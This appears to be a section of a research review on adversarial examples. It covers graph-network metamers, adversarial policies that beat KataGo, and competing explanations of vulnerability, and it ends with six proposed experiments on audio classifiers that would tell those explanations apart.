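In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the opposite failure, in which a network treats very different inputs as the same, as Feather and colleagues had done for hearing. They kept the graph's edges, replaced the node features with random ones, and adjusted these until the network's first layer responded almost as it did to the original graph. On the citation network Cora, the new features had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the originals, yet a common type of graph network gave 96.4% of the nodes the same label as before.

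Such metamers are hard to avoid. If a node has D features and the layer's output responds to r independent directions of change, the other D − r directions have almost no effect on it. For a layer with 64 units and 1,000 input features, that is at least 936 directions. Wider layers and adversarial training both made the networks more sensitive to large changes in the features. Superposition might predict that wider layers also resist attacks better, because they have more room for features at right angles, but Xu and colleagues measured metamers rather than attacks. They judged similarity by cosine, without a human comparison, because people can't easily recognise a list of node features.

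When they varied the edges instead, they found no metamers. The graphs they produced scored nearly 100% on a measure of structural similarity, but only about 80% of the labels matched. They conclude that small changes in structure can greatly alter a network's responses. However, their measure compares overall patterns of connection and can miss which nodes are connected, so the changes may not have been small.

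Xu and colleagues also retrained six types of network on each other's metamers. When tested on the original version of PubMed, another citation network, the retrained networks reached 71–78% accuracy, compared with 76–78% for networks trained on the original features. The metamers resemble the control dataset of Ilyas and colleagues, which kept only what an ordinary image network responded to. The result suggests that different designs can use much of the same information. However, the metamers kept the original edges, which could explain some of the accuracy because papers on similar topics tend to cite each other. The experiment also doesn't show whether the shared information is brittle.

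### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who will win, and uses search to look ahead. It learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, called an adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo.

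The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, a trick that wins only under scoring rules designed for computers. After the researchers blocked this trick, a second adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captured. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture. Although the second adversary loses to amateurs, it won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million.

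The weakness transfers to other Go programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the adversary's method from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but a retrained one beat KataGo again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo and training an adversary, and the other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer.

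| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same defence, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same defence, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries still used rings, in slightly different forms. Another adversary used a new attack that leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. It beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did worse when KataGo searched more. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause and suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to judge such rings correctly.

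*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) calls such strategies the equivalent of adversarial examples. The two are similar in that an optimiser finds the weakness, the weakness affects separately trained programs, and training against one version leaves the program open to others. But the adversary steers the whole game towards positions that KataGo rarely sees, rather than making a small change to a position that KataGo would otherwise judge correctly. Tseng and colleagues therefore define robustness without a perturbation budget, using whether a program makes losing blunders that a human wouldn't, how much computing it takes to train an adversary, and whether more search overcomes the weakness.

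The ring attack looks more like a gap in what the program has learned than a response to a meaningless detail, because people can see the ring and learn to defend against it. Go programs also have more ordinary gaps. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that were identical except for one stone that completed the ring, and found that the network's responses differed strongly in a few channels of one layer. This helps to locate the failure but doesn't show whether overlapping features caused it. The attack is therefore not evidence for or against explanations of why tiny perturbations work.

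In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested an attack closer to an ordinary adversarial example. They added one or two stones where they should make no difference, usually inside territory that one player already controlled. A stronger search had to confirm that the chances of winning had hardly changed. With two added stones, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of positions against networks without search. It also made KataGo, when simulating 50 continuations, choose a losing move in 58% of one set of games. Amateur players who checked a sample agreed in 90% of cases that the move was obviously worse.

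Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic, because KataGo also takes the recent moves as input and the added stones imply that it has just played a pointless move. Some of the errors may therefore come from an impossible history rather than from the stones. Still, with only two stones added to a board of 361 points, the errors can't come from thousands of tiny input changes adding up. They need another explanation, such as a brittle pattern learned from self-play or interference between features inside the network.

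## Experiments in audio that would separate the explanations

Several explanations of adversarial examples can be true at once because they concern different things. Non-robust features are patterns in the data, superposition is a way a network represents the data, and concentration of measure is a property of the space of possible inputs. The linear account describes how thousands of small changes add up once a network has a steep slope, so it is compatible with any explanation of where the slope comes from. For example, speech recordings could contain brittle patterns, a network could store those patterns in overlapping directions, and the resulting slope could extend over all 16,000 samples of a one-second clip.

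The explanations conflict when researchers present different ones as the main cause of the same errors. Ilyas and colleagues call vulnerability "a direct result" of sensitivity to patterns that generalise, although a footnote allows for other causes. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause, while Salvatore and colleagues name high-dimensional perceptual manifolds as the primary cause. One of these causes could still be a consequence of another.

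### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

A cause is necessary if no model is vulnerable without it, and sufficient if it makes a model vulnerable by itself. A contributing cause makes some models easier to attack but need not be necessary or sufficient.

None of the main explanations describes a necessary cause. Nakkiran's black and white pictures had no non-robust features, but a network trained on them was still vulnerable. Naive Bayes is easy to fool although it has no hidden layer in which features could overlap. Networks trained on two concentric spheres had adversarial examples even though the spheres have a codimension of only 1. A tilted boundary can pass close to every example even in two dimensions. All vulnerable models have a score that changes a lot over a short distance, but this is only another way of saying that they are vulnerable.

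Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning against two rival explanations. The first was that networks are vulnerable because they learn only to separate classes, not to model the inputs. They attacked a model that had learned to generate digits as well as classify them, and it still misclassified 97.5% of the attacked digits. The second was that each network has its own quirks, which averaging many networks would cancel out. But the average still misclassified 91.1% of digits when the attack targeted all the networks, and 87.9% when it targeted only one.

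Superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable in the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, provided that the overlaps affect the classes unequally. Heavy reliance on non-robust features is enough almost by definition, since an attacker can reverse them. Linear behaviour in many dimensions is not enough, because some linear models resist attack, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) also reports. High codimension is not enough either, since a nearest-neighbour classifier can resist attacks however many unused dimensions the data have.

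A cause that is sufficient to produce adversarial examples in an artificial task may contribute little in a real network. Stevinson and colleagues point out that an attack finds whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. Suppose an attacker can fool a network by reversing brittle patterns with a perturbation of length 0.5, or by exploiting overlaps with one of length 0.6. If training removes all the brittle patterns, the smallest successful perturbation grows only from 0.5 to 0.6. Robust accuracy against perturbations of length up to 1 stays at zero, and an experimenter who measured only that would wrongly conclude that brittle patterns had played no part.

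The causes can also depend on each other. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust if a network stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and non-robust if it overlaps with them. If so, the data alone would not determine which features are non-robust.

### A controlled comparison on images

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li et al., International Conference on Pattern Recognition) tested several hypotheses on images by changing one factor at a time. Its test of linearity, which varied the penalty on large weights, gave inconclusive results for accuracy.

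Li and colleagues then examined the output layer. A network's class probabilities normally add up to 1, so a network that gives nine digits a low probability must give the tenth a high one. They removed this constraint by giving each digit a separate probability. The network became less confident in its answers under attack, but not consistently more robust. It kept more of its accuracy than the ordinary network when each pixel could change by less than about 0.1, but less of it when larger changes were allowed.

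When the last layer was replaced with units that respond to the distance from learned centres, accuracy under strong attacks levelled off much higher. However, these units respond almost equally to all inputs far from their centres, which can leave a one-step attack such as FGSM without a useful gradient. The networks may therefore have been hard to attack with FGSM but not robust.

Li and colleagues removed the CIFAR-10 training pictures that ten small networks had all misclassified. A network trained on the rest was more robust than one trained after the same number of pictures were removed at random, though slightly less accurate on unaltered pictures. This fits Nakkiran's result, in which a network became vulnerable to adversarial examples when it was trained to fit wrong labels. On MNIST, networks that distinguished more digits were less robust, even when the number of training pictures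 stayed at 10,000. More classes could cause more interference, but they also give an attacker more wrong answers to aim for.

In their final experiment, Li and colleagues compared three tasks, each with 11 classes and 1,000 training pictures per class, using the same architecture. The classes in the first task were photo-editing styles applied to the same photographs, so pictures in different classes could be more alike than pictures in the same class. The second task used ordinary ImageNet categories. The third used bands of brightness, with every pixel chosen at random from within the band. Robustness rose with the ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them. It was lowest for the styles and highest for the bands, and it fell when the researchers made the bands overlap.

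Li and colleagues conclude that geometric factors cause adversarial examples directly, while statistical factors mainly raise the network's confidence in its errors. Their evidence for this is limited. They used only FGSM, partly because a stronger attack might have hidden the differences between networks. The three tasks also differ in much more than the ratio of distances, and none of the experiments tested non-robust features or superposition.

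A defence that reduces a supposed cause of adversarial examples and raises robustness provides only half of the evidence needed to confirm that cause, because the defence may work for another reason. Experiments should also make the supposed cause worse, which should lower robustness if the explanation is right.

### Conditions for all six proposals

The six experiments below are proposals. Five literature searches found no audio version of the first. There was no separate search for the other five, so audio versions of those may exist.

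Each experiment should use models that give a recording a single label, because attacks on whole sentences add difficulties. Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second recordings of spoken words, would suit most of these experiments. Every comparison should include several networks trained from different random starting weights.

The attacker should change the waveform. *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients* (2018) instead attacked the MFCC features of spoken commands, because these are the network's direct input. Attacking the features bypasses the front end, which computes them from the waveform, and may produce features that don't correspond to any sound.

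Experimenters should set the volume of each recording once, before the attack, and avoid later steps that change the volume much. In tests by Park and colleagues, adding faint noise and then rescaling the recording to its original peak changed the waveform about 350 times as much as the noise alone did. Rescaling to the original average power made almost no difference.

The attack should be PGD with many steps, and the main measurement should be the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each recording. Every attack should also be compared with random noise of the same strength. Carlini and Wagner found that noise too faint to change the transcript of normal speech still destroyed the effect of their attack, so tests with such noise can show whether a model's output depends on the perturbation's direction or only on its loudness.

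### Proposal 1: relabelled perturbations on spoken digits

This experiment would test whether audio perturbations contain patterns that help a model recognise ordinary speech. It would use recordings of the spoken digits zero to nine, with different speakers in the training and test sets. ESC-50, a standard collection of environmental sounds, would be harder to use because it leaves only 1,600 clips for training, or 32 per class.

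The experimenter would perturb each training clip of a spoken digit until a classifier classifies it as the next digit, with zero after nine, and change the label to match, as in the deterministic scheme of Ilyas and colleagues. The experimenter would then train a new classifier on these clips and measure how often it gives clean recordings their true label and how often it gives them the next digit's label.

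The three versions of the experiment differ only in the kind of perturbation. One uses PGD, and another uses the attack that Nakkiran designed to exploit the quirks of a single network. The third adds random noise of the same strength, so the new classifier can learn only from the audible digit. It should then label a clean "three" as "four" nearly every time and give the true label far less than 10% of the time. That rate of true labels is a fairer baseline than the 10% expected from random guessing.

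If PGD perturbations contain useful non-robust features, the new classifier should give the true label much more often than this baseline. If the perturbations exploit only random weights that training left unchanged, the classifier should do no better than the baseline. Superposition makes a less definite prediction, because an attack that exploits overlaps between features can also add some real evidence for the target class, which a new model could learn.

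A perturbation might also contain a faint but audible "four". To check for this, the experimenter could keep the perturbations below the masking threshold of Qin and colleagues, play each one alone, and ask listeners to name the digit. Goh's leakage test is a second check. If a linear model that uses only robust features also gives the true label more often than the baseline, audible patterns have leaked into the perturbations.

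The remaining variable to control is the front end. If the first classifier uses MFCCs and the second learns its own front end from the waveform, the second can't benefit from a pattern that exists only because of how MFCCs are calculated. Repeating the experiment with the front ends swapped would complete the test.

The result could well be negative. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) tested Ilyas and colleagues' hypothesis on small image models that learn to recognise one class and reject everything else. These models were vulnerable, but their non-robust features did not always help with classification.

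### Proposal 2: the same recordings at two sampling rates

An experimenter can increase the number of inputs without adding information by removing all sound above 4,000 hertz from one-second recordings and storing each one at both 8,000 and 48,000 samples a second. The two versions sound the same, but the first contains 8,000 numbers and the second 48,000.

For a linear score, the best perturbation has about √n times the effect of a random one with the same Euclidean norm, or about 89 times at the lower sampling rate and 219 times at the higher one.

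This increase alone would not show that a model had become easier to attack. It occurs even if the score does not depend on anything above 4,000 hertz, because random noise at the higher sampling rate has five-sixths of its energy above that frequency. The experiment should therefore measure how quiet the smallest successful perturbation is relative to the recording.

At 48,000 samples a second, the experimenter would run three attacks: one that can use any frequency, one limited to frequencies below 4,000 hertz, and one limited to frequencies above 4,000 hertz. The second attack can make the same changes to the sound at both sampling rates. The third can change the sound only in directions in which the recordings never vary.

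The √n rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues predicts that the unrestricted attack will succeed with perturbations √6 times smaller, or 7.8 decibels quieter. The explanation based on leftover random weights predicts nearly the same result. If the weights have a typical size of 1/√n, the attack below 4,000 hertz is equally strong at both rates, and the unused frequencies account for the entire increase in the unrestricted attack's strength. If training makes the network more sensitive to the frequencies that the recordings use, the increase should be smaller than 7.8 decibels. Smaller starting weights in the first layer should remove most of the increase, and larger ones should add to it.

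The non-robust features explanation predicts no change, because both versions contain the same patterns. The superposition explanation also predicts no change if the networks have the same number of units. If the attack below 4,000 hertz became stronger, none of these explanations would account for it, and the cause would probably be a difference in how the two networks trained.

Both networks should take the raw waveform, with first-layer filters that cover the same number of milliseconds. As a control, the experimenter could add a front end that measures only frequencies below 4,000 hertz. The networks would then receive nearly the same features at both rates, and the difference in vulnerability should disappear. Both networks also need to train on the filtered recordings, because Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues fooled leading audio classifiers with band-pass filters, which remove all frequencies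 outside a chosen range.

*A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) offers an earlier hint that the number of inputs matters. It found support vector machines more robust than deep networks on environmental sounds, and suggested that the support vector machines' low-dimensional features might be the reason. But the comparison changed both the type of classifier and the number of inputs, so it can't show which mattered.

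### Proposal 3: sounds made from known controls

Because nobody knows the exact manifold of natural recordings, an experimenter could use synthetic sounds whose manifold is known. A simple synthesiser could produce vowels from six controls: pitch, loudness, starting time and the frequencies of three resonances of the mouth and throat. The resonances would determine the class, such as "ee" or "ah". Stutz and colleagues did something similar with printed letters.

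*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) argues that the lack of well-controlled data prevents precise experiments on adversarial examples, and notes that people can't solve the concentric-spheres task in high dimensions. Synthetic vowels avoid both problems because they are well controlled and people can name them.

If the synthesiser is differentiable, the experimenter can calculate how much of a perturbation lies along the manifold. Write g for the synthesiser, z for its controls and J for the matrix of slopes of g(z) with respect to z. The part of a perturbation δ that lies along the manifold is

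J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀδ

and the rest is at right angles to it. A random perturbation of a one-second clip with 16,000 samples would have only about 1.9% of its length along the six directions.

This formula works only for very small movements, because the manifold of a sound curves sharply. If the frequency of a steady tone rises by half a hertz, the new tone is half a cycle out of phase with the old one after a second, although the two sound almost the same. The experimenter should therefore also search all settings of the controls for the sound closest to each adversarial example.

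The experimenter would train networks on different numbers of sounds, perhaps from 250 to 40,000. They would then attack each network by changing the controls, by changing the waveform only at right angles to the manifold, and by changing the waveform without restriction. If the boundary lies close to the data because training leaves some directions unused, more data should protect against attacks on the controls but hardly affect attacks on the waveform. Smaller starting weights should help only against attacks that leave the manifold.

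Superposition also predicts perturbations that leave the manifold. Stevinson and colleagues expect this because natural data don't activate features in the combinations that an attack needs. The direction of a perturbation therefore doesn't distinguish the two explanations, but the effect of the starting weights might.

The experimenter could use the same synthesiser to test the non-robust features explanation by adding a faint tone to 95% of the "ee" sounds and 5% of the "ah" sounds. The tone predicts the class, but an attacker can add or remove it with only a small change to the audio. If networks rely on such patterns, their vulnerability should rise and fall with how reliably the tone predicts the class.

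The classes need a gap between them, such as a range of resonances that the synthesiser never uses, because otherwise the experiment would count many errors near the true boundary. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) found many adversarial examples within the training distribution, concentrated near the true boundary between categories. Models began to resist them only with extremely large training sets. The synthesiser's six controls also produce far less variety than real speech has, so results from synthetic vowels may not carry over to recordings.

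### Proposal 4: narrow layers and uneven overlaps

An experimenter could vary how much the class directions overlap in an audio classifier by changing the width of a narrow layer just before its output. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Stevinson and colleagues, narrowing this layer also lowered ordinary accuracy a lot. The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Widening the layer from 20 to 100 dimensions raised accuracy there only from 66.3% to 70.2%, while the average overlap between classes fell from 0.16 to 0.06. An audio version should therefore use many classes, such as 100 common words cut from read speech, with layers of 20, 30, 50 and 100 dimensions.

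Changing the layer's width also changes how much information it can pass on. A stricter experiment would fix the width at 50 dimensions and vary only the arrangement of the class directions. Stevinson and colleagues note that two output layers of the same rank can have entirely different patterns of interference. The experimenter could choose the 100 directions in advance and keep them fixed during training. One arrangement would spread the directions as evenly as possible, and the other would crowd some together.

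Crowding also brings certain words closer to each other, which makes them easier to confuse for an ordinary reason. The comparison should therefore use only pairs of words whose two directions are equally far apart in both arrangements. For a source word s and a target word t, the interference from the other words is

sum over j ≠ s, t of (wⱼ·(wₜ − wₛ))²

where wⱼ is the direction for word j. Superposition predicts that among pairs that are equally far apart, those with a larger sum will need a smaller perturbation. It also predicts that the attack will change the scores of unrelated words in proportion to their overlaps. As a control, random movements of the layer's output that cause the same change of word would show how much of this pattern is unavoidable.

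If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, it should not differ systematically between the arrangements, since the recordings and the width stay the same. Leftover weights in the first layer should not produce a difference either, because they don't depend on the output layer. The linear account predicts that vulnerability will follow the size of the gradient, but interference also increases vulnerability by making the gradient larger. This experiment can therefore show whether overlap matters, but it can't distinguish superposition from the linear account.

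### Proposal 5: transfer and similarity of representations

One experiment would measure how similar two models' internal responses are and plot this against the share of attacks that transfer between them. Olivier and colleagues have already done part of this experiment with speech recognisers, but they did not measure how much the models' features overlapped.

The models would have the same architecture and learn to recognise single words. They would be pretrained on no speech, 960 hours or 60,000 hours, the amounts Olivier and colleagues used for Wav2Vec2-type recognisers. They found that a source model pretrained on 60,000 hours usually produced more transferable attacks than one pretrained on 960 hours. Among models with the same amount of pretraining, some would share their starting weights and others would not. All the models should have similar accuracy, and all the attacks should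 have the same signal-to-noise ratio.

One common measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment. The experimenter plays the same clips to two models and records the responses of one layer in each, with one row per clip and one column per unit. After subtracting each column's average, call the two tables X and Y. Their similarity is

‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets of responses differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. This suits the superposition account, in which a rotation of all the internal directions leaves the best attack unchanged. A comparison of the models' input gradients would be less informative, because two models with similar gradients are vulnerable to the same small perturbations almost by definition.

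If similar arrangements of features cause transfer, models with more similar responses should share more attacks, and pretraining should make no further difference among equally similar pairs. Shared non-robust features would also make transfer rise with similarity, so plotting transfer against similarity can't distinguish the two explanations. If leftover random weights cause transfer, attacks should transfer only between models with the same starting weights.

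The similarity measure has the same value in both directions, but adversarial examples often transfer better from one model to the other than in reverse, so similarity can at most explain the average of the two transfer rates. Two models might also respond alike to clean speech and differently to perturbed speech, so the experimenter should measure similarity on both.

### Proposal 6: perceptual manifolds of sounds

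Salvatore and colleagues found a link between robustness and dimension in image networks, but it may be partly due to their sampling, which started from noise. An audio experiment should therefore start sampling from white noise, near silence and recordings of other classes. It should also make the two corrections that the image experiment needs: set a confidence threshold suited to each network, and continue sampling until the starting point no longer affects the samples.

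The experiment needs networks that differ in robustness, which adversarial training can produce. *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (2020) applied it to six deep networks that classify environmental sounds. Their accuracy fell considerably, but they became more robust against six kinds of attack.

If high-dimensional manifolds cause vulnerability, the measured dimension should fall as robustness rises, regardless of the starting point. If the dimension depends mainly on the starting point, the correlation found in images probably came from the sampling.

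Audio networks also allow a test that standard image networks don't. A typical front end turns the 16,000 samples of a one-second clip into about 6,400 numbers, for 64 frequency bands in each of 100 frames. At any recording, at least 9,600 directions of change therefore have almost no effect on the network. The region of inputs that the network classifies confidently must extend in all these directions, even if the network is very robust. If the high dimension of this region alone caused vulnerability, no amount of adversarial training could make such a network robust. Human hearing is similar, since the recordings that people hear as "seven" include every inaudible variation of each one.

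Using too few clips would also make the measured participation ratio too low. If N clips vary equally in D dimensions, their participation ratio is only about ND/(N + D), rather than D. Getting within 10% of the true value for 16,000 dimensions would take about 144,000 clips per class. Using quarter-second clips sampled at 8 kHz would reduce this to about 18,000.

### Predictions compared

The table lists what each explanation predicts. "Unused directions" is the explanation that training leaves random weights on directions where the data don't vary. "None" means the explanation makes no clear prediction. Concentration of measure has no column because none of the experiments tests the limit it sets on every possible classifier.

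| Experiment | Linearity | Unused directions | Non-robust features | Superposition | High-dimensional perceptual manifolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Relabelled digits | None | New model gives shifted labels | New model often gives true labels | Some true labels possible | None |
| 2. 8,000 and 48,000 samples a second | Attacks succeed with up to 7.8 dB quieter sound at the higher rate | Same, through unused frequencies | No change | No change | None |
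| 3. Synthetic vowels | None | Attacks leave the manifold; smaller starting weights help | Attacks get easier as the faint tone predicts the class better | Attacks leave the manifold | None |
| 4. Uneven overlaps at a fixed width | Vulnerability follows gradient size | No change | No change | Word pairs with more interference are easier to attack | None |
| 5. Transfer and similarity | None | Transfer only with shared starting weights | Transfer rises with similarity | Transfer rises with similarity | None |
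| 6. Manifold dimension | None | None | None | None | Dimension falls as robustness rises, from every starting point |

Non-robust features and superposition are the hardest pair to separate, because both predict the same result in the transfer experiment and both could produce some true labels in the relabelling experiment. It would help to combine the first and fourth proposals by making relabelled clips with two classifiers, one with evenly spread class directions and one with crowded directions, and training a new classifier on each set. If crowding adds a weakness unrelated to useful patterns, the crowded classifier should be easier to fool, but the new classifier trained on its clips should be less accurate on clean speech than the other new classifier. If attacks on both original classifiers exploit the same useful patterns, the two new classifiers should be about equally accurate.
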